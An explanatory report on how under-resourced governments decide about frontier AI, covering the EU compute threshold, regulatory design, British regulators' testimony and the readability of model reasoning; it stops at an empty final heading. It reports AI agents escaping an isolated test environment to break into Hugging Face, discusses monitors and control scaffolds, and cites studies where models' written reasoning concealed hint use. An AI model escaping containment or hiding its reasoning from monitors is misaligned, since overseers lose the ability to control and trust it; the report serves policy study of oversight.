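# How governments with limited expertise make technical decisions about AI

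## What governments have to decide and why they lack the expertise

AI regulation is the set of laws, orders and official tests that governments use to try to limit the harm artificial intelligence does. The hardest part is regulating a handful of companies called frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train models at or near the highest capability of the day. To train a model, a developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through a program with billions of adjustable numbers, and the resulting numbers are the model. Because the developer doesn't write the model's abilities in by hand, it has to test the model to find out what it can do. Governments have to make decisions about these models even though the developers have most of the people, records and computers needed to test them.

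### Four decisions

As developers train larger models, governments have to decide at what size oversight should start, because an office that tried to examine every model would be overwhelmed. They usually measure size by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). The European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold. Choosing a good threshold requires knowing how capability grows with compute, and that relationship keeps changing. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) draws on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to note that much recent progress in mathematics and software engineering came from further training after the main run and from extra computation while the model answers. Training compute does not include the computation used while answering.

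Architecture is a model's internal design. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning as text, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a supervisor can read that text for signs of trouble. Engineers could also build a model that does this reasoning in long lists of numbers instead of text. To decide whether such a model is acceptable, an official has to know how faithfully the text reflects the underlying computation and how much capability a developer would give up by keeping the reasoning in text.

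The deployment decision, the one the public notices, is whether a developer may release a model and to whom. To make it, an official needs an evaluation, which is a structured test of what the model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are measures against harmful use, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or adding a second program that blocks them.

Control concerns what happens if the model itself misbehaves. Developers surround a model with monitors, restricted permissions and isolated computing environments, together called a control scaffold, and claim that these will contain it. These measures do not always work. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) escaped their isolated environment during an internal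 OpenAI test of hacking skill and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Expertise has four parts

To make these decisions, a government needs people who know the subject, as well as access to the model and the developer's internal data, computing power to run its own tests, and the legal power to obtain all of this when a company is unwilling to help.

The aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in illustrates that technical skill is not enough without access to information. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations with plenty of skilled staff, wrote a 91-page report on it. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told the Broadband Breakfast panel that they worked unpaid, without all the relevant files, and with $400,000 in credits that OpenAI supplied for running its models. He concluded that outsiders still did not know how deep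 the hack went into OpenAI's systems. This is one panellist's account, and the reviewers might describe their terms differently. But a team of government scientists working on those terms would not have been able to find out either.

Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that a regulator with legal power but no expertise can order a company to be transparent and then be unable to tell whether it has been. The company can meet its legal duty by handing over a correct description of its system without the regulator learning anything from it. The paper's argument is conceptual, and it does not measure how often this happens.

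Testers need computing power because rare failures take many attempts to find. Suppose that a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who runs 1,000 attempts has about a 90 percent chance of missing the failure, and needs roughly 30,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. In a product with millions of users, a failure at that rate would happen often. The cost of testing rises quickly when each attempt is a long task by an agent, and a tester who relies on the developer's credits can do only as much testing as the developer pays for.

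As for access, a developer that grants it voluntarily can narrow it or withdraw it, most easily when the results begin to look bad.

### Information asymmetry and the two errors

Economists call it information asymmetry when one party to a transaction knows more than the other about something that matters to both. In *Management-Based Regulation*, a study of rules on food, chemical accidents and pollution, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) assume that a firm can generally work out how to reach a public goal more easily than the government can. But the firm has little reason to pay for reaching that goal or to reveal what it knows about the effects of its conduct. If its analysis identifies a measure that would help the public but cost the firm money, the firm has reason to hide the finding.

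An AI developer knows more about its model than the regulator does. It has watched the model through months of training and knows which tests the model failed before it passed, while the regulator sees a finished product and a document about it. But developers are often unsure about their own models, and governments know some things that companies do not, such as what their intelligence services have learned about people trying to build weapons.

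An official who decides with poor information can err by blocking a safe model or allowing the release of a dangerous one. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *H* the harm from releasing a dangerous one, and *B* the benefit lost by blocking a safe one. On average, blocking loses (1 − *p*)*B* in benefits and releasing causes *pH* in harm, so blocking is the better choice when *p* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *H*). If the harm would be 99 times the lost benefit, blocking is the better choice at any probability above 1 percent.

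Nobody can fill in these values with much confidence, and the formula ignores intermediate options such as delaying a release or limiting it to a few customers. But it does show that a stricter or laxer official only trades one error for the other, and that reducing both requires better evidence about *p*. The developer has most of that evidence, but it also profits from a release while much of *H* falls on other people, so even its honest estimates of *p* deserve some suspicion.

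Governments also have to decide when to make rules for AI. According to Xavier's summary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma" because acting early may lock in weak or badly aimed rules, while waiting for more evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

### Three ways to write the rule

How much a regulator has to know depends partly on the kind of rule it writes. Coglianese and Lazer sort rules by whether the government steps in at a firm's planning, acting, or output stage.

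A government can prescribe the equipment or steps that firms must use, which Coglianese and Lazer call technology-based regulation. For example, a rule could allow AI developers to test a model's hacking skill only on machines with no internet connection. Compliance is fairly easy to check, but the rule is hard to write because the regulator must know what works for every firm and keep the rule correct as the technology changes. Coglianese and Lazer think this approach is viable where firms are similar and their methods are stable. Otherwise, the rule demands too much of some firms and too little of others, and firms lose the incentive to look for better methods. Frontier AI is a poor candidate on at least the second condition, since its methods are still changing.

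Performance-based regulation prescribes a result and leaves the method to the firm. A rule might require a model to refuse a stated share of dangerous requests in an official test. China's test before public release, one of the later cases, is close to this. The regulator no longer needs to know how to build a safe model, but it has to measure safety. Coglianese and Lazer allow for a stand-in measure if it tracks the real outcome well. Whether a refusal score tracks the harm that a model does in use is a technical question, and a regulator that gets it wrong will enforce a poor measure of safety.

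Management-based regulation requires a company to plan and document how it manages risk, without prescribing a design or a result. Under American food safety rules, for example, a meat plant must list the hazards at each stage of processing, find the points where it can control them, set a limit for each point, monitor the limits, keep records, and correct what goes wrong. The plant needs no approval in advance, but federal inspectors may read the plan and the records and take their own samples. In AI, the nearest equivalents are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes these laws as requiring the biggest frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and notify the state of serious safety incidents.

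Coglianese and Lazer think the case for this design is strongest when the government can neither measure the result at reasonable cost nor find one technology that suits everyone. They were writing about the meat and chemical industries, two decades before these laws, but their description fits frontier AI rather well.

Requiring firms to write a plan may not be enough, as Coglianese and Lazer's model of the firm's choice shows. Planning costs the firm *C*, and carrying out the plan brings it a net payoff *M*, which it can only estimate until the planning is done. If the estimate exceeds *C* and *M* turns out positive, the firm will plan and act without any law. If the estimate is below *C* but *M* would turn out positive, the government need only force the firm to plan, because the firm will then carry out the plan in its own interest. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals relies on firms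 responding this way. It requires them to plan but lets them ignore the plan, and in one survey about 80 percent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. In the case that Coglianese and Lazer think is most common, the firm expects planning to be a loss and acting on the plan would also be a loss, so the government has to enforce both.

A safety measure that holds back a profitable model belongs in that last group, so the government still needs skilled staff with inside access to judge whether a developer's framework is good and whether the developer follows it. Coglianese and Lazer also warn that if the government only makes firms carry out their plans, firms may stop planning so that they don't discover expensive duties. An AI developer that must act on every danger it finds, but need not search for any, has the same reason to look less hard.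 Under management-based regulation, officials need to know less about building models, but they have to recognise good management, and Coglianese and Lazer concede that what counts as good is ambiguous.

### The gap among ordinary regulators

Most AI oversight happens outside specialist institutes. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported that Britain has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI and none devoted to it. Three of them gave evidence at a parliamentary hearing on 4 February 2026, and the transcript, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), shows unusually clearly which parts of the necessary expertise each one has.

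Ofcom, the communications regulator, has about 100 technology experts, around 60 of them in AI and machine learning, according to its witness, Andrew Breeze. He said that Ofcom had the resources to meet the challenge. However, its powers cover only the use of AI in the sectors it regulates. It has no powers over what Breeze called the "upstream layer", where developers build and train the models. For that layer, it relies on conversations with the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models.

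The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) has nearly the opposite problem. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said that it could already demand the data behind a system that seemed to discriminate, but that it lacked capacity. Its budget has been £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to carry out its legal duties, and she said the budget had lost 35 percent of its value over ten years. She thought social security was one of the areas that was poorly covered. The tax authority had used AI to look for child benefit claimants who had left the country, and she said that in 63 percent of those cases the people had not left for good.

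William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, thought its powers were sufficient, and it is due to get more. A new law will let the ICO require a technical report from an outside party and make the company pay for it, which gives the office access to expertise it does not have on staff. Malcolm also admitted that there are open questions about the models themselves. For example, people have a right to have their data deleted, but a company cannot simply delete it from a trained model.

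Baroness Chakrabarti, a committee member, asked whether any of them could approve or refuse a new AI product before release, as a medicines regulator can with a drug. Stephenson and Malcolm said their bodies could not.

Some of this testimony supports the view that Britain lacks money and coordination more than it lacks legal powers. Stephenson wanted the government to start by funding the existing regulators properly, including for work with one another. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* quotes the ICO telling the same inquiry that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". Four regulators already coordinate through a forum on digital matters, but Breeze thought four was about right, since each additional member makes the forum harder to run.

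Lord Holmes, in *the urgent need for uk ai legislation now*, says that having many regulators without AI experience amounts in practice to having no competent regulator. A witness in October 2025, in a transcript from UK Parliament, found the regulators "not well resourced or empowered to address AI". In September 2026, the chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for new legislation and a single AI regulator able to enforce it, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI*. The longer text of that press release, which Wired-Gov reprinted under the same title, adds that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or stop a release, and that developers deal with AISI voluntarily because it has no statutory power. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the government's deadline for a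 reply has since passed without any commitment.

Regulators have an interest in asking for money, and perhaps also in saying that nobody needs a new regulator, so their evidence should be treated with some caution. Still, the two camps are partly talking about different decisions. The EHRC and the ICO deal mostly with discrimination and personal data in systems already in use. They have powers over these matters, and a larger budget would buy more enforcement. Decisions about scaling, architecture, release and control concern the developer, and more money for the EHRC would not give anyone in Britain the authority to hold back a model. A new regulator could be given that authority, but with a budget like the EHRC's it would soon be telling the government that it needed more money, much as Stephenson did.

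If Ramzanali and Lenhart are right, the United States is no better placed. In an opinion piece, they argue that recent state laws and federal actions depend on a public body with deep technical and legal capacity, that no such body exists, and that one should be created.

Of the ten cases that follow, the first five concern decisions and the last five concern ways of obtaining expertise. The European compute threshold is a decision about scaling, and the dispute over readable reasoning is about architecture. The US order that took Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 offline and China's fixed test both concern deployment, and the Hugging Face breach concerns control. The last five cases cover the European AI Office, the British and American testing institutes, California's disclosure duty, the private auditors of Illinois and California, and the regulators of aircraft and medicines, who have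 dealt with better-informed companies for far longer.

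## The European Union's compute threshold for large models

The European Union chooses which AI models to watch most closely based mainly on how much computation was used to train them. Under Article 51 of its AI Act, a general-purpose AI model (one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks) falls into the most heavily regulated class by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces this through its AI Office. Negotiators agreed on the threshold in 2023, and developers have since come to rely on several ways of making models more capable that the amount of training computation reflects poorly or not at all.

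### How Article 51 works

The Act requires every company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model has "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the economy or society, its developer must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. A developer that releases a model openly can skip some of the paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk.

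Under the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model that exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP is only presumed to have them, so its developer can dispute the classification, and the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold.

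*Article 52* of the AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it intends to apply this rule. Developers set aside computing power well before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the run begins and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, they have to keep checking, because later training may push the total above it. The notification gives the figure to two significant digits and describes how the developer calculated it. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its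 enforcement on them.

A developer may argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the burden of proof is on the developer. The European Commission wants benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, and strongly advises developers to add anything else that bears on capability, such as the architecture, the number of parameters and the training techniques. It will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. It won't accept the argument that safeguards make the model safe, because reducing risk is one of the duties that the classification imposes. Those duties apply while officials consider the case. If they grant the exception, the developer must notify them again when the facts change substantially.

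A developer that wants to avoid the extra duties has to give the regulator information it would otherwise struggle to get, which is perhaps the cleverest part of the design.

For models below the threshold, the Commission has to make the assessment itself. It can designate a model on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a panel of scientific experts, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. As reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the training compute (or a stand-in such as cost, time or energy), and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Six months after designation, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. If a developer fails to notify the Commission when required, the Commission can still designate the model and may fine the developer.

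The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Article 51 requires it to amend the number by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act lets the Commission alter a technical part of a law by itself, although the European Parliament and the member states' governments can block it.

### Counting the operations

Developers can estimate training compute from the hardware or from the model, and the European Commission accepts either method. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips *N* by the seconds they ran *L*, their peak speed *H* and the share of that speed they achieved *U*:

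*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

In one of the Commission's worked examples, an Nvidia H100 chip runs at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 23 days.

For many large language models, a simpler approximation works:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *P* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and *D* is the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to run the model (a multiplication and an addition) and roughly four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, which gives the 6. The formula assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token.

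Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. With 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the result is about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that the Austrian regulator RTR gives the same figure for Meta's Llama 3 405B. When a developer publishes both numbers, anyone with a calculator can check whether its model is above the threshold.

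The formula covers a single pass of ordinary training, but developers do much more than that. As a general rule, the European Commission counts all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities before deployment. This includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data, and generating artificial training data that are not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100.

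Developers don't have to count the compute used to test the model, to run experiments that helped only by teaching their staff something, or to train auxiliary models, such as one that scores the main model's answers. They also don't have to count the compute used to train a larger "parent" model from which they distil a smaller one, which is a major exclusion.

The estimate must be accurate to within 30 percent in the developer's best judgement. A developer that reports 8.0 × 10²⁴ might have used 1.04 × 10²⁵ and be above the threshold. That error is tolerable if the number is only used to find models worth a closer look.

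### Who answers for a modified model

Many companies take another developer's model and train it further. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of a new model, with its own legal duties, if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 405-billion-parameter model, a third would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the 10²⁵ threshold. If the original model has systemic risk and the company cannot find out or estimate its training compute, the cutoff is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP instead. If a modification to a systemic-risk model exceeds the cutoff, the new model has systemic risk too.

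The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the rule applies to modifiers only in exceptional circumstances, and the Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications may currently qualify. It set the threshold as a proportion of the original model's training compute because training on a given amount of data takes more computation in a larger model, so a fixed number would have treated companies differently depending on the size of the model they started from.

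The compute used to modify a model is a fair measure of burden but a poor measure of danger. Someone can fine-tune a model to stop refusing dangerous requests with a tiny fraction of its original training compute. The Commission reasons that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee what a very large modification will do, which implies that the developer should cover smaller ones in its risk assessment. But a developer that has released its model for anyone to download cannot stop this tampering, even if it foresees it.

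The one-third rule doesn't apply to developers that keep training their own models. The Commission treats all work after the start of the main training run as part of the same model, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages and giving each a new name.

### Where the number came from

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that legislators set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were then developing. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the threshold. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes the number as an initial threshold to adjust over time and supplement with capability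 benchmarks.

Much of the technical work came after the political decision. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, had advised on the Act since 2020. But it began studying the technical side of the general-purpose chapter only after the Council and Parliament reached their deal in December 2023, according to the editors' preface in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025). The JRC concluded from its study that more scientific work was necessary, so from September 2024 to June 2025 it ran a pool of 15 outside experts, who produced six reports and commented on the guidelines.

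The outside experts the Commission turned to also had trouble getting information. Erben and colleagues, who wrote the report on compute, note that several companies had recently released reasoning models, but only the Chinese company DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods or how it allocated its compute. They based much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies, so they depended on what people at the regulated companies were willing to tell them. They thought their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

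The United States set its threshold ten times higher. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a size that, by Belfield's account, no training run had exceeded a year later. The American threshold was meant for the next generation of models, while the European one was meant for the generation that already existed. A model like Llama 3 405B exceeds the European threshold but not the American one. The order mainly required developers to provide information, whereas the AI Act requires them to assess and reduce risks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California later adopted a threshold that combines compute with revenue.

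Two governments considered the same few companies in the same year and set compute thresholds a factor of ten apart. Neither they nor anyone else had measured the point at which models become dangerous. The governments were mostly choosing how many developers to burden, and how soon.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, argue that training compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve oversight. It correlates with capability and risk, can be expressed as a number, can be measured early in a model's life, and can be verified by outsiders. In their view, no other proposed metric does as well on all of these together. They would use compute only as an initial filter that triggers notification and closer examination. That examination, including evaluations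 and risk assessments, would help determine what safety measures the developer should take.

The correlation rests on scaling laws, measured regularities in how a model's performance improves as developers add parameters, data and computation. These laws describe averages across similar training runs, so they support the claim that a much larger run will usually produce a more capable model. They give much less reason to think that something important happens at 10²⁵ operations.

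A compute threshold appeals to a regulator with few experts mainly because it takes almost no work to operate. If the trigger were a capability, such as being able to help a novice make a pathogen, somebody would have to design the test, agree on a passing score and run it on every plausible model just to find out which models needed testing. With a compute threshold, each developer does a calculation that it would need for its own budget anyway, and the regulator's specialists can focus on the few models above the line. Belfield adds that we often learn what a model can do only after a developer has trained or even released it. Somebody could steal a finished model before the regulator had heard of it.

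Compute is also harder to hide than a capability. Erben and colleagues point out that a third party such as a cloud company may be able to verify how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's trade secrets. They also discuss comparing a developer's hardware-based estimate with one based on the model's dimensions, protecting whistleblowers, and monitoring large clusters of chips for undeclared runs. These are proposals, and the Commission mostly relies on what developers report. Still, an official who doubts a claim about compute has something physical to check, unlike one who doubts a claim such as "our model does not deceive its users."

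Finally, cost tracks compute, so the filter lands on companies that can afford to comply. A university laboratory will not cross 10²⁵ by accident.

Lennart Heim is an author of both *Training Compute Thresholds* studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate teams would be. But Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation between capability and the compute of the main training run has weakened, and they still consider compute the best available proxy before deployment.

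### Algorithmic progress

Developers find better designs, cleaner data and more efficient training methods, so they need less computation each year to reach the same capability. If efficiency triples every year, then after two years a developer can match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP using a ninth of the compute, or 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the developer needs a thirty-sixth, or 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The true rate is uncertain and probably differs between capabilities, but at either rate the compute needed quickly falls further below the 10²⁵ threshold.

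| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

The Commission uses 10²³ FLOP as a rough guide to whether a model is general-purpose at all. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, then after three years a model as capable as those at the large-model threshold in 2023 would take less compute than that to train.

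Whether this is a defect depends on the threshold's purpose. If it is meant to catch every model that could do a particular kind of harm, it should fall by a factor of three or six every year, and would soon cover thousands of small projects that the Commission could never supervise. If it is meant to identify the most advanced models of the day, it should rise, because the leading developers benefit from the same efficiency gains and have also been spending more on compute.

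The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so it leans towards finding those models. The Commission interprets the definition as a moving standard. Erben and colleagues recommend the same approach, with the threshold aimed at the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because tracking a fixed level of capability becomes harder as algorithms improve.

A moving standard is workable, but a model that can help someone build a weapon may drop out of the regulated class when better models come out, even though it still has that ability. The European Commission mentions that society may adapt to more advanced models, and sometimes it will, for instance when software companies use AI to fix the flaws that AI can find. For biological weapons, adapting would require something like better vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment, which don't arrive as quickly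 as new models.

### Capability that the count misses

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the training program adjusts it towards the kinds of attempts that scored well. The Commission counts any computation that directly changes the parameters, which includes reinforcement learning. This makes total computation a less reliable guide to a model's abilities. A given amount of computation spent on practising mathematics may improve a model's mathematics far more than the same amount spent on predicting general text, so two models with equal totals can have very different abilities. Reinforcement learning also makes the total harder for outsiders to check. The formula 6*PD* covers the text that a model learned from, so if the developer keeps its reinforcement learning secret, an outsider's estimate is only a minimum.

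The count also leaves out the computation that a model uses while answering. Erben and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it replies, as an example of how this computation can improve capabilities. A customer who lets a model work on a problem for an hour may get a result that nobody would get in ten seconds. Changing the 10²⁵ figure can't fix this, so the regulator has to test the model with as much computation as a determined user could afford.

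Distillation is the easiest way to produce a strong model that falls below the threshold. A developer has a large model generate answers and trains a smaller one to imitate them. For example, a 405-billion-parameter parent might write one trillion tokens, which takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP at two operations per parameter for each token. The developer then trains a student of 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, including those from the parent, for another 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the European Commission's rules, the student's total is about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a sixth of the threshold, because the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the parent does not count. Excluding all of the parent's training compute understates what the student can do, especially when distillation works well, but including all of it would overstate the student's abilities because the student will usually be weaker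 than its parent.

Compute can also misrank the largest models. OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, or of GPT-5, released that August. But GPT-5 probably took less, even though it was more capable, because OpenAI put more of its effort into training after the main run. Both models are very likely above 10²⁵, so the European threshold would cover them both, but a higher threshold could fall between them and cover GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5.

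Heim and Koessler can fairly reply that a filter may make mistakes as long as a later step corrects them. A false alarm is easy to correct because the developer has a reason to contest it. When the filter misses a dangerous model, the developer has no reason to mention it, so the Commission or its scientific panel must notice the model unprompted and make the case for designation. Distillation and longer computation at the time of use both cause the filter to miss models in this way. The threshold saves expert labour on the models it catches, but a regulator that wants to find the others still needs people who follow the field closely.

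### Proposals to change the trigger

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary document on how to comply with the Act, was written on the assumption that about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, according to its drafters' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because one company can have several models. The models are hard to count exactly because developers of closed models seldom publish their training compute, and estimates near the threshold can easily be wrong by enough to put a model on the wrong side of it.

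Governments began asking for a change before the rules applied. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, also supported a revision. So people who wanted lighter regulation and people worried about the risks were both calling for an update, though they might well have disagreed about its contents. The Commission planned to brief the member states in September 2025.

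Meanwhile, the JRC's experts were working on measures that might supplement compute. The European Commission (2025) released their six studies that October. They included a proposal for identifying high-impact capabilities directly and another on safety benchmarks. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a third study, which proposed using the number of people who use a model, or its reach, as an indicator of systemic risk.

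Reach, revenue and capability tests each measure something that compute does not, but each has a drawback as a first filter. Reach shows how many people a faulty model could affect, but a regulator learns it only after release, and a model with few users can still help one of them do great harm. Revenue is easy to check, and using it spares small companies. However, it describes the developer rather than the model, so a new company with plenty of investment and no sales could train a dangerous model without meeting the threshold. Capability tests come closest to measuring what the law is about, but they require a finished or nearly finished model. Someone also has to keep updating them, because developers may train for any test whose contents they know.

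It is probably sensible to keep compute as an early warning and use capability tests to decide doubtful cases above or below the threshold. Heim and Koessler similarly urge regulators to update thresholds and complement them with other metrics. If the Commission only raises the threshold, it will reduce its workload but miss more small, capable models. With capability tests, it could raise the threshold and still catch them.

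In its plans for 2026, the Commission seemed to favour reviewing only the compute threshold, and not the criteria for systemic risk. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal note that the news service MLex had seen. It lists a review of the threshold among the priorities and the criteria among the items that the Commission had given lower priority. It was unclear whether the Commission would still work on the criteria that year. In April, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had still not committed to any update.

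The threshold in Article 51 was still 10²⁵ floating-point operations on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission gained the power to fine developers who break these rules. A developer whose model is above the threshold but much less capable than the leading models can ask for an exemption, and officials must judge its benchmark results and forecasts case by case. If tens of models exceed the threshold, these requests could take up much of the expert time it was supposed to save.

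## Judging an architecture by whether its reasoning can be read

Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in how easy it is for a supervisor to follow what they are doing. In September 2026, press reports claimed that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was designed to do part of its reasoning in lists of numbers instead of a readable chain of thought. Regulators now have to consider whether to treat such models differently.

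### How written and latent reasoning differ

A language model turns each token of text into a list of several thousand numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic on it. The model uses the list that leaves the last layer, called the hidden state, to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again at the first layer.

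The standard design is the transformer. When a transformer processes a new token, each layer can use numbers that lower layers computed for earlier tokens. But a result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only as a token. A large model can multiply 17 by 24 inside its layers, but a plan with hundreds of dependent steps won't fit there, so the model has to write some of the steps down and read them back.

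In latent reasoning, the model uses its last hidden state directly as the next input instead of converting it into a token first. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for doing this called Coconut. Skipping the conversion lets far more information through, because a token chosen from 100,000 options carries at most about 17 bits, while a hidden state made of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold up to 65,536. One hidden state can therefore represent several possible next steps at once, while a written sentence usually commits to one. Coconut did better than written reasoning on some logic problems that require a lot of search.

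*Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes a training process in which developers start with written reasoning and replace its steps with latent ones in stages. The model still gives its answer in text, but a supervisor who opens the log finds lists of numbers between the question and the answer.

Some designs fall in between. SoftThinking feeds back a weighted mixture of tokens, such as 60 percent "add" and 40 percent "subtract". A looped transformer still writes out its reasoning, but it runs some or all of its layers several times before producing each token, so more of the work can happen between written words.

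### Why researchers want to keep the text

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), which describes readable reasoning as a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. A person or a second program can read a model's reasoning and look for an intention to misbehave. The opportunity is fragile because developers could lose it by changing how they train models, for instance what they reward in reinforcement learning, or by adopting an architecture that reasons in latent states.

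The case for relying on a model's written reasoning is strongest when the model cannot do a task without it. If a harmful plan takes more steps than the model's layers can handle, the model has to write part of the plan where a monitor can see it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a brief from an industry body, recommends that developers prefer architectures with this limit, all else being equal, until other ways of inspecting a model are as informative. The brief allows other considerations to override this preference, so a company that could cut its costs with a model that reasons internally instead of in text would probably find a reason to do so.

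However, written reasoning can be incomplete. FoxxeLabs' *Cross-Industry AI Safety Coalition Warns of Shrinking Window for AI Reasoning Oversight*, a secondary account, describes experiments in which researchers gave models hints to the answer. The chain of thought disclosed the use of the hints 25 percent of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent of the time for DeepSeek's R1. An official reading it would usually not have learned that a hint had shaped the answer.

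But using a hint takes hardly any reasoning, so a model can do it without writing anything down. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier experiments showing that when a task is hard enough, the model needs the written steps to complete the computation. So the text can be a fairly good guide to long plans even if it is a poor guide to small influences.

How much a supervisor can rely on a model's written reasoning depends on how much the model can do without it, and a change of architecture may alter that. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that developers need ways to test which dangerous capabilities a model has without its chain of thought before they can base a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) on reading it.

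### What happened with GPT-6 Astra

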